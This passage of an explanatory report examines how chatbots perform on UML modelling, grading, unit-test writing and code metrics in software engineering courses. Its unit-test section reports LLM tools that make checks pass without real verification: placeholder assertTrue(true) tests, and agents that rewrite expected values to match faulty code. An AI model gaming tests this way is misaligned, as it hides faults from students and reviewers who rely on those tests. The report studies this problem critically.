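| Seibert (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling* | GLM-5.1, best of two prompts | 74.6 | 78.0 | 70.1 |

Relationships score lowest in every row. One likely reason is that requirements often do not fully specify them. Rahmanian and colleagues give the example "students enrol in courses", which names both classes but does not specify how many courses a student can take or whether the enrolment needs its own class, for example to hold a grade.

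DeepSeek-R1 often quoted a phrase from the exercise in its reasoning and then drew a conclusion that the phrase did not support. In one exercise, a project produces a system. The model repeated part of the description and then chose a composition, which would mean the system could not exist without the project. A student may take the quotation as proof that the conclusion is correct.

GPT-4o scored low partly because strict matching counts a relationship only if it joins the right classes in the right direction and has the right type. When Giannouris and Ananiadou also accepted any line between the right two classes, the score rose from 46.2 to 63.6. So GPT-4o often connected the right classes but gave the relationship the wrong type or direction. These mistakes still matter for students, because the difference between an association and a composition is part of what the course teaches.

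Seibert tested GLM-5.1 and another recent Chinese model, Kimi K2, on a benchmark of 53 descriptions and reference diagrams. The scores in the table cover 45 of them. A program scored the models' diagrams, and in an earlier comparison its scores for classes and relationships had a correlation of only 0.42 with human experts' scores. It also tended to overrate relationships, so GLM-5.1's 70.1 is probably too high. However, both models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores.

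### Better prompts and a second look

A more careful prompt helps a little. Rahmanian and colleagues based a new prompt on their error types and tested it on 13 exercises with the three models in the table. They instructed the models to support each class with a quotation from the exercise, give multiplicities only where the text justified them, and reread the requirements before finishing. Overall F1, the average of the scores for classes, attributes and relationships, rose by 4.0 percentage points. Relationship scores improved in all three models but remained the lowest.

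Accepting the two extra classes in the movie-shop example would raise overall F1 by almost as much, because an 11-point gain in one of the three scores adds nearly four points to their average. The researchers reduced this problem by also checking the exercise text when a diagram differed from the reference. In an automatic comparison without this check, the choice of reference could easily affect the score as much as the prompt does.

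They also tried a second pass, in which the model compared its PlantUML code with its own reasoning and corrected any differences. Overall F1 fell by about a point in two models and rose by about a point in the third. This may be because matching the code to the reasoning doesn't fix mistakes in the reasoning itself.

Giannouris and Ananiadou's system, NOMAD, can instead check the diagram against the original requirements. With GPT-4o, this raised its average score on one large example from 84 to 89, mostly by improving the attributes. The two experiments used different models and exercises, but checking against the requirements seems better because it can reveal a misreading that the plan and the diagram share.

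NOMAD also divides the work into steps, with separate calls to the model to find the classes and attributes, find the relationships, combine them, and write the PlantUML. On the large example, a sales database with 21 classes, this raised the strict score for relationships from 52 to 92. But the researchers had generated the requirements from the reference diagram by fixed rules, so each association had a sentence giving its multiplicities. On eight smaller exercises written by people, which are closer to most coursework, the score rose only from 46 to 50.

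### Defects in larger diagrams

Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three larger systems, with one attempt at each. The systems were a parking lot, an online cinema and a question-and-answer site like Stack Overflow, with 13 to 28 classes each. Together, the expert diagrams had 47 core classes, meaning classes that the requirements mention directly. GPT-4 found 28 of them, DeepSeek-R1 36 and o1-preview 44. The models did much worse on ten classes that the experts had added for running the system, such as an administrator. o1-preview found one of these, and the other two models found none.

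All three models confused associations with compositions. GPT-4 used no inheritance in the parking lot and cinema designs, but too many levels of it in the question-and-answer site design. SDMetrics, a tool that checks the structure of a design, also found unused classes and circular dependencies between classes.

The researchers then tried to repair the diagrams with further prompts. To recover missing classes, they told the model what kinds of things usually become classes and had it go through the requirements again. In the six diagrams that lacked core classes, average coverage rose from 71% to 85%. For relationships, they had the model explain how association, aggregation and composition differ and then redesign the diagram. This cut a weighted error score by 46% on average. A similar procedure for inheritance raised the average share of groups that matched the expert's from about half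 to 69%. Finally, they gave the model each fault that SDMetrics had found, and all of those faults disappeared.

The published "repair rates" of 85% and 69% are therefore the levels the diagrams reached after repair, and the diagrams had reached most of that level before it. The study also didn't compare repair with a second attempt without repair instructions, so some of the improvement may be ordinary variation between runs.

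The error score can also fall when the corrected diagram is still wrong. In the parking lot diagram, a display should have been linked to the lot by composition. DeepSeek-R1 first drew an association, then changed it to an aggregation, which is still wrong but counts as a milder error.

The perfect result for the faults that SDMetrics found should also be treated with caution. In the question-and-answer site, GPT-4 had given both the general class Item and its subclass Question an attribute called "content". The repair renamed them "itemContent" and "questionContent", which removed the warning. But Question still inherits "itemContent", so each question now has two attributes for its content. Deleting the duplicate would probably have been better.

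These models are well behind those of late 2026. Even o1-preview, which found the most core classes, dates from September 2024, and current models would very likely do better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 are more recent, but none of these studies tested the leading chatbots of late 2026, so we don't know how often those chatbots still draw the wrong kind of relationship.

### Students modelling with ChatGPT in 2023

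The first evaluations suggested that chatbots struggle with relationships and large diagrams. Cámara and colleagues tested ChatGPT on UML in 2023. According to Giannouris and Ananiadou's summary of the results, the notation was generally correct, but ChatGPT made serious errors in diagrams with more than 10 to 12 classes. It was better at writing formal constraints, rules that a diagram cannot show, such as a ban on negative credit. Its answers also varied considerably with the wording of the prompt.

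In 2024, De Bari and colleagues compared solutions by a human and an LLM on their 20 exercises. They judged each diagram's notation, meaning and clarity, and its distance from the reference solution. The LLM's diagrams were generally understandable but often incomplete or incorrect, especially in the more complex exercises. This seems to conflict with the finding that DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors when descriptions were longer, but long descriptions aren't necessarily complex, and the two studies counted different things.

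Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How LLMs Aid in UML Modeling*, studied UML modelling by students who had a chatbot's help. In June 2023, 45 software engineering students at Wuhan University handed in diagrams for a mail-order system like the one above, along with their chat histories. Nearly all had used ChatGPT. The researchers gave each part of a diagram, such as its classes or relationships, either one point or none.

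Gürtl, Schimetta and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback on Student-Generated UML and ER Diagrams Using Large Language Models*, quote success rates of 91% for attributes, 75% for operations, 66% for classes and 25% for relationships. Under the original scoring, these are the shares of diagrams that earned the point, but the paper presents them as the shares of elements that ChatGPT identified correctly. A student who got one essential relationship wrong lost the whole point, so 25% does not mean that three quarters of the relationships were wrong.

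The students also drew use case diagrams, which show who uses a system and what for. Every student connected the users to the right tasks, but only 8 of the 45 showed that a gold customer is a kind of customer. They had just spent three months learning to draw such diagrams. Either they overlooked the same thing as ChatGPT, or they accepted its answer without comparing it with the description. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made their diagrams better or worse.

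### Chatbots as graders

The same research group then had GPT-4o grade 40 student reports on this assignment, each with a use case diagram, a class diagram and a sequence diagram (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing UML Diagrams by GPT*). They left out another 20 reports because GPT-4o had trouble reading hand-drawn diagrams. They gave GPT-4o the assignment, the reference diagrams, a detailed marking scheme and an instruction not to be too rigid about names.

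GPT-4o gave an average of 7.20 points out of 11, compared with 8.38 from the human graders, and scored only two reports higher than they did. In the worst case, its mark was 3.75 points lower. Some of the difference came from rigid marking. GPT-4o took off points for a use case called "Check Order" because the reference had "Check Order Status". It also gave no credit for a class called Notification where the reference had BackOrderNotifier, although the human graders considered the two partly equivalent.

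In the class diagrams, however, Wang and colleagues counted only 20 cases of excessive strictness and 91 in which GPT-4o misunderstood the marking scheme. Most of the trouble came from the scheme's wording. A diagram earned the full point for its classes if it had at least eight of the ten in the reference, and otherwise lost 0.2 points for each missing class. For a student who had four of the ten, the human graders counted only the four classes needed to reach eight and took off 0.8 points. GPT-4o counted all six missing classes and gave zero. The human graders knew the intended rule, but GPT-4o's reading fits the written one at least as well. A clearer scheme might have removed much of the gap between GPT-4o's grades and theirs.

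GPT-4o also misidentified relationships in 19 of the 40 class diagrams. In one case, it took off points for a missing inheritance between GoldCustomer and Customer that the student had drawn correctly. Such mistakes could do more harm in feedback than in grading, because a teacher can still correct a mark, but a student who trusts the comment might change a correct diagram. GPT-4o did notice some real faults that the human graders had overlooked, such as a missing link between Order and Invoice. Neither the human graders nor GPT-4o assessed multiplicities, because the reference diagram or most of the students' diagrams lacked them.

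Gürtl and colleagues built a tool called DUET that gives feedback instead of marks. GPT-4o converts the student's diagram and the teacher's reference into PlantUML, and a smaller model lists the differences and writes hints. The hints identify parts of the diagram worth another look without marking them right or wrong. This suits exercises with several good solutions, since a difference from the reference isn't necessarily an error. But if GPT-4o misreads a line during the conversion, the student may get a hint about a difference that doesn't exist.

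The researchers showed DUET to two lecturers and four teaching assistants but did not measure its accuracy or its effect on students. All six liked the idea of immediate feedback that students could use repeatedly. Four worried about its reliability, partly because the same diagram could get different feedback each time. Two of the teaching assistants also thought students might use it to generate a solution instead of working one out.

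## Unit tests: when a passing test proves little

A unit test is a small program that runs one part of the code and compares the result with an expected value. A pass shows only that the two agree. If a chatbot took the expected value from the code itself, the test will pass even when the code is wrong. Chatbots often do this, and the usual measures of test quality don't reveal it.

### A mistake at exactly 50 euros

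Suppose an exercise describes an online shop that charges 5 euros for shipping, except that orders of 50 euros or more ship free. All totals are whole euros. A student writes this Python function:

```
def shipping_cost(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The student should have written `>=` instead of `>`. As it stands, the function charges 5 euros for an order of exactly 50 euros, which should ship free. The student now pastes the function into a chatbot, without the exercise, and asks for tests. A typical reply might be:

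```
assert shipping_cost(80) == 0
assert shipping_cost(20) == 5
assert shipping_cost(50) == 5
assert shipping_cost(51) == 0
```

Each line calls the function and reports an error if the result differs from the number on the right. All four tests pass. The third expects the wrong charge, but the chatbot could not have detected this from the code, because the same function would be correct for a shop that gave free shipping only above 50 euros.

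Testers call the source of a test's correct result a "test oracle". Here, it should have been the exercise, but the chatbot had only the function. Given the exercise, it could have written `assert shipping_cost(50) == 0`. That test would have failed because the function returns 5, and the student would have found the mistake.

The wrong test can also do harm later. If the student notices the mistake and changes `>` to `>=`, the chatbot's third test will fail, and a student who trusts the tests may undo the correction.

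### Coverage and mutation score

Line coverage is the share of the code's lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes the tests trigger across all decisions, such as `if` statements. The tests with 80 and 20 euros bring both to 100%, since one order ships free and the other doesn't. Coverage measures only which code ran, so it would still be 100% if the tests called the function and ignored the results.

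Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants a small fault in each, such as a changed number or comparison, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests have detected a fault if at least one of them fails. Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could detect them, and *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) gives the usual definition, which leaves them out:

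mutation score = faults detected ÷ (faults planted − changes that make no difference)

The table shows six changes that a tool might make to the shipping function.

| Planted change | Tests that detect it |
|---|---|
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 80, 51 |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 20, 50 |
| `total > 50` becomes `total < 50` | 80, 20, 51 |
| `total > 50` becomes `total > 51` | 51 |
| `total > 50` becomes `total >= 50` | 50 |
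| `total > 50` becomes `total >= 51` | None, since it makes no difference for whole euros |

The tests with 80 and 20 euros detect three of the five real changes, a mutation score of 60%. All four tests together detect all five, so the score is 5 ÷ (6 − 1), or 100%. But the fifth change in the table is the correction that the function needs, and it counts as detected because one test has the wrong expected value. The student now has four passing tests, full coverage and a mutation score of 100%, but the function still overcharges for an order of 50 euros.

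Mutation score is still useful when the code is correct, because it can expose tests that run all the code but check little of what it does. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), LLM-written tests for one program had 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, checked whether coverage and mutation scores predict how many real bugs the tests find. They had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 methods from Java projects, once from the buggy version of each method and once from the corrected one. When the models saw correct code, the models whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to find more bugs (a correlation of 0.86). When they saw buggy code, coverage was a poor predictor of whether the tests would find the bug.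 Mutation score doesn't apply in that case, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass, and a test that reveals the bug fails.

One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should return "true" if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returned "false" when the characters matched but the types differed. A model wrote a test that expected "false" when it was shown the buggy version, and one that expected "true" when it was given the same prompt with the corrected version.

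### Keeping the code out of the prompt

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how faulty code affects the tests a model writes after it. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved standard Python exercises, and the researchers kept some of the faulty solutions. Tests that the models wrote in a new conversation, from the exercise text alone, found about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation after the faulty code. A student who asks for a program and then types "now write the tests" is in the second situation.

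Adding the exercise text to a prompt that already contains the code helps surprisingly little. With both, the models found on average 1.9 percentage points more faults than with the code alone, and 13.2 points fewer than with the text alone. So the student with the shipping function would probably do better to start a new conversation with the exercise and the function's name, but without the code, than to add the exercise to the existing one.

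The models did no better when prompted to reason step by step or question their own tests, and slightly worse when prompted to summarise the code first. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a summary is still derived from the code, even though it may sound like a specification. A summary of the shipping function would probably repeat the code's rule that orders above 50 euros ship free.

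Even 25% is a low rate, but Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that few of the exercises' own tests exposed, and several of the models were small. Larger models would probably find more, and many student mistakes are easier to catch. Line coverage was above 95% for every model both with and without the code, so a student would not have seen the difference in a coverage report.

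Models often choose test inputs that are good enough to trigger a fault, meaning that the input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that LLM-written tests triggered faults at rates of 32% to 62% across four sets of programming tasks. They detected faults at rates of only 3% to 8%, because detection also requires the test to expect the right result. The researchers then kept the inputs and had the model work out new expected results from the task description. A student can also keep the chatbot's inputs and work out the expected results by hand.

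### What a coding agent fixes by running the tests

Many LLM-written tests fail for simpler reasons. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models each use four methods to write tests for 895 complex Java functions, producing 14,320 test files. About 10% of the files did not compile, and another 10% compiled but failed when run. GPT-5.4 did best, but 13.4% of its files were unusable. Such errors show up as soon as a coding agent runs the tests, and the agent can usually fix a missing name or a wrong type.

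One of the four methods was Panta, a tool that runs tests and repairs them. Only 27 of its 3,580 files failed in the ordinary ways, but another 1,073 were placeholders containing `assertTrue(true)`, which passes whatever the code does. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) discusses a less obvious version of this problem, in which a test gets its expected value by calling the code it is supposed to check, as in `assert shipping_cost(50) == shipping_cost(50)`.

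Running the tests helps much less when the expected value is wrong. In 623 of the files, or about 4%, a test expected something other than what the function returned. Shi and colleagues treated the functions as correct, so they counted all of these as errors in the tests. An agent working on a student's program can't assume the program is correct. A failed test may mean that either the test or the program is wrong, and running it again won't show which. If the agent changes the expected value to make the test pass, it may turn a good test into a bad one. In the shipping example, it would change the correct 0 for an order of 50 euros to a 5.

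Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often something like this happens. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three large programming libraries, and kept the faults that the libraries' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code and had up to six turns to make them pass. It saw the original code and the faulty changed code, but never the correct new version.

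Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests expected the faulty result, so they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2% to 5% revealed the fault. The model had not managed to make these tests pass, and most tools of this kind would have discarded them. The remaining tests either passed on both versions or failed on both.

After all the later changes in the study, between 83% and 91% of the bad tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In a long team project, students could therefore inherit a test that treats a teammate's mistake as correct behavior. An agent that also has the assignment text might do better than Claude did here, but the results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that it won't reliably use the text when it also has the code.

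Correct tests can also leave out important cases. Among the Java tests that ran, the models tried a negative number in 23.8% of the cases where one was relevant, a missing value in 34.8% and an empty one, such as an empty list, in 38.8%. For true-or-false inputs, the average was above 93%. The models also rarely checked what a function does when something goes wrong. They were better at cases they could infer directly from the code, so a chatbot might well test the shipping function at 50 euros and never try a negative total. People who write tests also tend to concentrate on normal inputs.

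### ChatGPT and a testing textbook in 2023

Software testing courses also teach theory. In *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education*, Jalil, Rafi and colleagues (2023) started with 40 questions with published solutions from the first five chapters of a widely used textbook. They excluded nine that required something ChatGPT could not produce at the time, such as a screenshot, and asked it each of the remaining 31 (77.5%) three times.

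The researchers report that 55.6% of the answers and 53.0% of the explanations were correct or partly correct. These figures cover only the 27 questions that were parts of a longer exercise, with all parts of an exercise asked in one conversation. When the researchers asked each part in a separate conversation, the figure for answers fell to 42%. Across all 31 questions, the published counts give 61% for answers and 59% for explanations, somewhat higher than the percentages people usually quote.

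ChatGPT did best on questions that asked only for code, getting five of six fully correct (83.3%), compared with five of nine concept questions (55.6%) and five of 16 questions that combined the two (31.3%), though there were few questions of each type. Many of the combined questions showed a faulty program and asked the student to explain the fault or to find a test that runs the faulty line without producing a wrong result.

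In one of them, a Java function was supposed to count the numbers in a list that are odd or positive. It missed negative odd numbers because it checked for a remainder of 1 after division by 2, and in Java the remainder for −3 is −1. The question included a list for which the function returned 2 instead of 3. ChatGPT proposed adding a check for a missing list, which was unrelated to the fault. It found the real problem only after the researchers ruled that check out.

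Jalil and colleagues also asked ChatGPT how confident it was. When it replied "highly confident", about half of its answers were wrong. The study is from early 2023, and the certification exam results mentioned earlier suggest that newer models are better at testing theory.

### How students test with a chatbot

Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman (2025), in *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing*, watched 12 undergraduates at Delft University of Technology write tests for two short text-processing methods from a Java library. All had passed a software testing course. They could use the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, however they liked. The researchers recorded the students' screens, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

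Each student did two tasks, for a total of 24 sets of tests. The researchers classified these by who thought of the tests and who wrote the code. ChatGPT mostly did both in ten cases, and the student did both in seven. One student wrote the code for ChatGPT's ideas, another had ChatGPT write the code for the student's own ideas, and the other five cases were mixed.

The students' average mutation score was 89%, compared with 79% for six sets of tests that professional developers had written without AI for the same methods in an earlier study. No way of dividing the work with ChatGPT was clearly better than the others. However, 17 of the 24 sets had the same score as the library's own tests, so there was little room for a difference to show. The division of work might matter more on a harder task. Ardic and colleagues cite a study by Mezzaro and colleagues in which students who relied heavily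 on a GPT-based assistant wrote fewer effective tests and learned less.

Every student who asked ChatGPT for a complete set of tests had to correct some of them by hand, usually by changing an expected value. One of the methods being tested returns the first character of a text and the first character after each separator. For "Customer: Service: Team", with the colon as the separator, ChatGPT gave "CST" as the expected value. The method returns a C and two spaces, because a space follows each colon.

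The code in this study was correct, so when a test and the code disagreed, the student could safely change the test. If students did the same with their own code, they could hide a fault. Most students read the documentation, which says what the method should do, only once and near the start. They spent between 8% and 40% of their time studying and thinking about the code. Reading the code and running the tests are useful, but neither shows whether the code does what the documentation says. In the interviews, students often complained about the quality of ChatGPT's tests, but some felt less responsible for tests they hadn't written and were more inclined to accept them.

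*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students with newer chatbots do less of the work themselves. In the study, 18 students received two complete Java programs with lists of requirements and were asked to write tests. Ten used a general-purpose chatbot of their choice, and the other eight used TestCompass, a course assistant that suggests what to test but doesn't write the tests.

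| | Chatbot | TestCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Tests submitted, task 1 | 28.3 | 12.0 |
| Tests submitted, task 2 | 27.6 | 17.9 |
| Mutation score, task 1 | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Mutation score, task 2 | 91.5% | 80.8% |
| Minutes spent on the tests, task 1 | 11.1 | 22.3 |
| Minutes spent on the tests, task 2 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The differences in mutation score were not statistically significant, but with so few students, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for the chatbots. Few of the chatbot group's tests contained errors (0.3% in the first task and 2.6% in the second). Yet only five of the ten chatbot users ran their tests or looked at the results in the first task, and six in the second, compared with seven of the eight TestCompass users each time. The chatbot users mostly got good tests, but many had no direct evidence that the tests were good. They also spent less than half as long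 on the tests as the TestCompass users.

One of these students instead asked the chatbot for a list of cases to test and a file of unfinished tests, and told it to leave the rest for the student to write.

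## Code metrics and code quality: chatbot estimates against measuring tools

A code metric is a number computed from source code, such as the number of independent paths through a function. Students may ask a chatbot to calculate a metric, explain what it means, or change their code to improve it. A chatbot's success at one of these tasks is little evidence that it can do the others. For example, it may miscount the paths but still explain the metric well, or it may lower the count without making the code better.

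### Cyclomatic complexity by hand

Thomas McCabe proposed the best-known code metric, cyclomatic complexity, in 1976 to identify parts of a program that would be hard to test or maintain. It treats a function as a graph. The nodes are the steps, and the edges are the possible moves from one step to the next. With *E* edges, *N* nodes and *P* separate graphs, the formula is:

V = E − N + 2P

For a single function, *P* is 1, and *V* equals the number of decisions plus one. A decision is a point where the program can go two ways, such as an `if` or a loop. The following Python function adds up the shipping charges for a list of orders:

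```
def shipping_total(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order.express:
            total += 10
        if order.fragile:
            total += 3
        if order.price < 50 and not order.gold:
            total += 5
    return total
```

Each of the nine lines below the first is a node. The `for` line and the three `if` lines each have two outgoing edges, the four lines that set or change `total` each have one, and the last line has none. That makes 12 edges, so V = 12 − 9 + 2 = 5. Adding one to the number of decisions (one loop and three conditions) also gives 5.

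The last condition has two parts joined by `and`. If the price is 50 euros or more, Python skips the second part, so many definitions treat each part as a separate decision. The graph then has 10 nodes and 14 edges, and *V* is 6. Radon, a popular metrics tool for Python, counts this way. According to *CRScore* (2024), Radon gives an A to code with a complexity of up to 5 and a B from 6 to 10, so the counting rule alone can change this function's grade.

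*The cross cyclomatic complexity* (2020) points out that *V* is also an upper limit on the number of tests needed to take every branch. The shipping function needs only one test, with a list of two orders, one that incurs all three charges and one that incurs none.

Other metrics describe classes. Coupling is usually the number of other classes a class is connected to. Cohesion is how far the methods of a class work on the same data, and tools usually measure the lack of cohesion (LCOM). *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) calculates the share of methods that don't use each attribute, then averages these shares. *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics* (2026) uses a variant called LCOM4, which counts the unconnected groups of methods. Suppose an Order class has two methods that use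 only its list of items and two that use only its address. Its lack of cohesion is 0.5 by the averaging method and 2 by LCOM4. A student who asks a chatbot for "the LCOM" could get either value.

### Why a chatbot can miscount

A metrics tool typically turns the code into a tree of statements and adds one for each decision. A chatbot without tools generates the number as text. It has to find every decision, apply one counting rule throughout and keep track of the total to get the number right. DeepSeek-V3 even miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Listing the decisions before giving the total probably helps, but the model can still skip one.

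A chatbot that can run code avoids this problem by writing a program to do the counting. If `source` contains the text of the function, four lines of Python are enough:

```
import ast
decisions = (ast.For, ast.While, ast.If, ast.ExceptHandler)
tree = ast.parse(source)
print(1 + sum(isinstance(n, decisions) for n in ast.walk(tree)))
```

This prints 5 for the shipping function every time. Adding `ast.BoolOp`, Python's name for expressions with `and` or `or`, to the list of decisions gives 6. But Python stores `a and b and c` as a single expression, so the program would add one where the usual rule adds two. Running code makes the count repeatable, but the code can still apply the wrong rule. It is safer for the chatbot to run an established tool such as Radon.

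The same division of labour could help with harder questions about code. In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025), models did poorly when they had to write out which functions call which others, or how data moves through a program. Prompts that asked for reasoning did not help. In one approach in *Less Is More* (2026), a model turns a question about a Java project into a query, and an analysis program called Joern runs it.

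### What researchers have tested

Few studies seem to test directly whether chatbots calculate code metrics correctly. A related study, *Is It Possible to Use ChatGPT to Perform Measurements?* (2025), had GPT-4o read written requirements and estimate functional size, a measure of how much a system does. The results were neither accurate nor reproducible, mainly because GPT-4o could not reliably identify the users and data movements that the method counts. Requirements leave more room for interpretation than code does, so chatbots may well do better at counting decision points in a function.

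*Evaluating Source Code Quality with Large Languagem Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o by having each score the overall quality of 1,641 Java classes from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores correlated with the maintainability ratings of SonarQube, a widely used static analysis tool, but those of the stronger GPT-4o diverged from them. Overall quality has no agreed formula, and SonarQube's rating is only one way to define it, so the divergence doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse at judging code.

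Other researchers use a tool, rather than the chatbot, to measure code. *Explaining Code Risk in OSS* (2025) explores how well an LLM can explain metrics, including coupling and cohesion, to newcomers on a project. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Improving Code Quality* (2025), ChatGPT rewrites Python code and SonarQube measures it before and after. Neither study tests whether the chatbot can calculate the metrics itself.

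Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) provide the most useful indirect evidence in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*. They gave two open code models 300 short Python functions and asked what each would return for a particular input. They grouped the functions by cyclomatic complexity and by how deeply the loops and conditions were nested. The shipping function would be in the medium group.

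| Complexity | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | CodeLlama-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Medium | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| High | 52.8% | 47.2% |

The models also did worse on complex functions when asked about a function's purpose, variables or behaviour in unusual cases. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell from 100% to 75% and CodeLlama from 90% to 60%, but each group had only 20 functions.

These tests measure comprehension rather than the calculation of metrics, so a model could predict the wrong result for a function and still count its `if` statements correctly. The main test also allowed no reasoning steps or tools, and both models are much weaker than the chatbots of late 2026. Complexity may not explain the whole decline, because the most complex functions came from two collections of harder problems that supplied none of the simple functions. But if models miscount for similar reasons, their estimates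 will be least reliable for complicated functions, which are the most worth measuring.

### Measuring tools disagree too

*Software Metrics and Multi-lingual Code* (Zarić and Rakić, 2024) compares the results of several tools on the same Java and C programs. No metric had the same value in every tool. Cyclomatic complexity varied least, but two commercial tools gave averages of 3.25 and 3.12 for one set of C programs, while two open-source tools averaged 6.10. Part of that gap may come from averaging over whole files instead of functions. Some tools also did not follow the published formulas. One reported 1,704 for Halstead volume, a metric based on the numbers of operators and operands, but the published formula gives 2,408 from that tool's own counts.

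Even carefully built tools can give different complexity totals because they define the total differently. Lizard, a tool for many programming languages, adds one for every function. *PyReprism* (2026) reports that these additions make up 62% of the total in a typical Java file, so a tool that counts only decisions would give a much lower total. PyReprism estimates complexity by counting decision words in the text of the code. When the comparison left out Lizard's extra points, the two tools ranked Java files in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.94 after adjusting for file size). But the share of files with values within two points of each other ranged from 60% to 98%, depending on the language.

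So if a chatbot gives 5 for the shipping function and Radon gives 6, the chatbot isn't necessarily wrong. The student can ask it which decisions it counted. If it lists the loop and the three conditions, it used the other rule. If it left out the loop but counted both parts of the last condition, it reached 5 by mistake.

### Fixing PMD warnings with ChatGPT

PMD is a static analysis tool, which checks code against fixed rules without running it. Its warnings cover things like naming, unused variables and overly complex methods. *Nurturing Code Quality* (AlOmar, 2025) describes an assignment in which 155 students at two US universities used ChatGPT to deal with these warnings.

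Each student ran PMD on an open-source Java project and chose at least ten warnings, including at least one from every category that applied. They then used ChatGPT, mostly the free version 3.5, to help decide whether and how to fix each one. Their grade depended on whether they understood the issue and gave either an acceptable fix or a good reason to reject the warning. Together, the students covered 1,658 cases.

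Students reported that ChatGPT fixed the code 85.9% of the time. In 20.4% of the reports, a suggestion broke something, for example by causing a compiler error or a test failure. In 13.6%, the new code had other PMD issues.

AlOmar presents these figures as percentages of students, but they are probably percentages of cases, because no whole number of students out of 155 gives 85.9%. The same percentages appear in an earlier paper, *Cultivating Software Quality Improvement in the Classroom* (AlOmar and Mkaouer, 2024), which covered 102 students and 1,230 cases. The later percentages may therefore leave out about a third of the 155 students.

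ChatGPT did best when the problem was in one place. For one method with a cyclomatic complexity of 39, it suggested splitting the code into smaller methods, which reduced the complexity to 12, still above the limit of 10 that McCabe recommended, as *The MalSource Dataset* (2018) mentions. ChatGPT did badly on "God classes", very large classes that control much of a program, because the class and the code it depended on did not fit into the prompt. Design problems also took students the longest, about 7 minutes on average, compared with under 4 for the next slowest category. Current models can take in far more code, and a coding agent can search the project and run PMD after each change.

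Removing a warning sometimes made a code metric worse. In one case, ChatGPT's fix for a "best practices" warning increased the method's cyclomatic complexity. ChatGPT also dismissed some warnings as false alarms, including one about a long variable name. It may have been right about the name, since the rule measures only length, not whether a long name is helpful.

AlOmar concludes that the assignment taught students to be sceptical of ChatGPT, and many of their comments fit this. One student called it "perfect as a code-companion but not as a replacement", and another noticed that ChatGPT's corrections sometimes changed the logic slightly. But the study did not test whether students checked more carefully in later work. The assignment made many errors easy to notice, because students could run PMD again and some had tests that failed after a bad change. In a project without good tests, a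 small change in logic could easily go unnoticed.

### Lower numbers and better code

Splitting a long method often makes code easier to read, but it can lower the complexity metric even when readability doesn't improve. If a student moves the three conditions of the shipping function into a separate function, the simpler counting rule gives the original function a complexity of 2 and the new one 4. The highest value falls from 5 to 4 and the average from 5 to 3, but the sum rises from 5 to 6 because the rule adds one for each function. The program still makes the same decisions. The change is an improvement only if the new function makes the code easier to understand or reuse.

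Cyclomatic complexity also does not depend on how the decisions are arranged. Three nested conditions add as much as three in a row, although nested ones are usually harder to follow. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) explains that a newer metric, cognitive complexity, takes nesting into account.

Cyclomatic complexity may not reveal much beyond the length of the code. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared metrics with the maintenance histories of 118 components from 18 open-source projects. After they controlled for code size, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and maintenance effort was only 0.06. These applications were built around LLMs, so much of their logic is in prompts instead of code. However, the researchers also cite work on other software in which most class metrics were no longer linked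 to faults after controlling for size.

Researchers who study student code often use metrics without treating them as direct measures of quality. *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of team projects, reports average cyclomatic complexity, the amount of error-handling code and the share of comment lines in this way.

*Does ChatGPT Help Novice Programmers Write Better Code?* (2024) more readily equates better metric scores with better code. It compares 16 students who took an introductory Java course in 2022, before ChatGPT, with 22 who took it in 2023 and could use ChatGPT for the exercises. The median cyclomatic complexity of the submitted code was 9.17 in 2022 and 7.27 among the ChatGPT users, whose code also broke fewer style rules. The apparent conflict with Aragonés-Soria and colleagues, who found ChatGPT's code poorly designed, may arise because beginners'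 exercises require much less design.

The groups were small and came from different years, so other differences between them may have contributed to the lower numbers. The tools also measured code that ChatGPT had helped to write, so the lower numbers do not necessarily mean that the students had learned to write simpler code.

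## How students come to use answers without checking them

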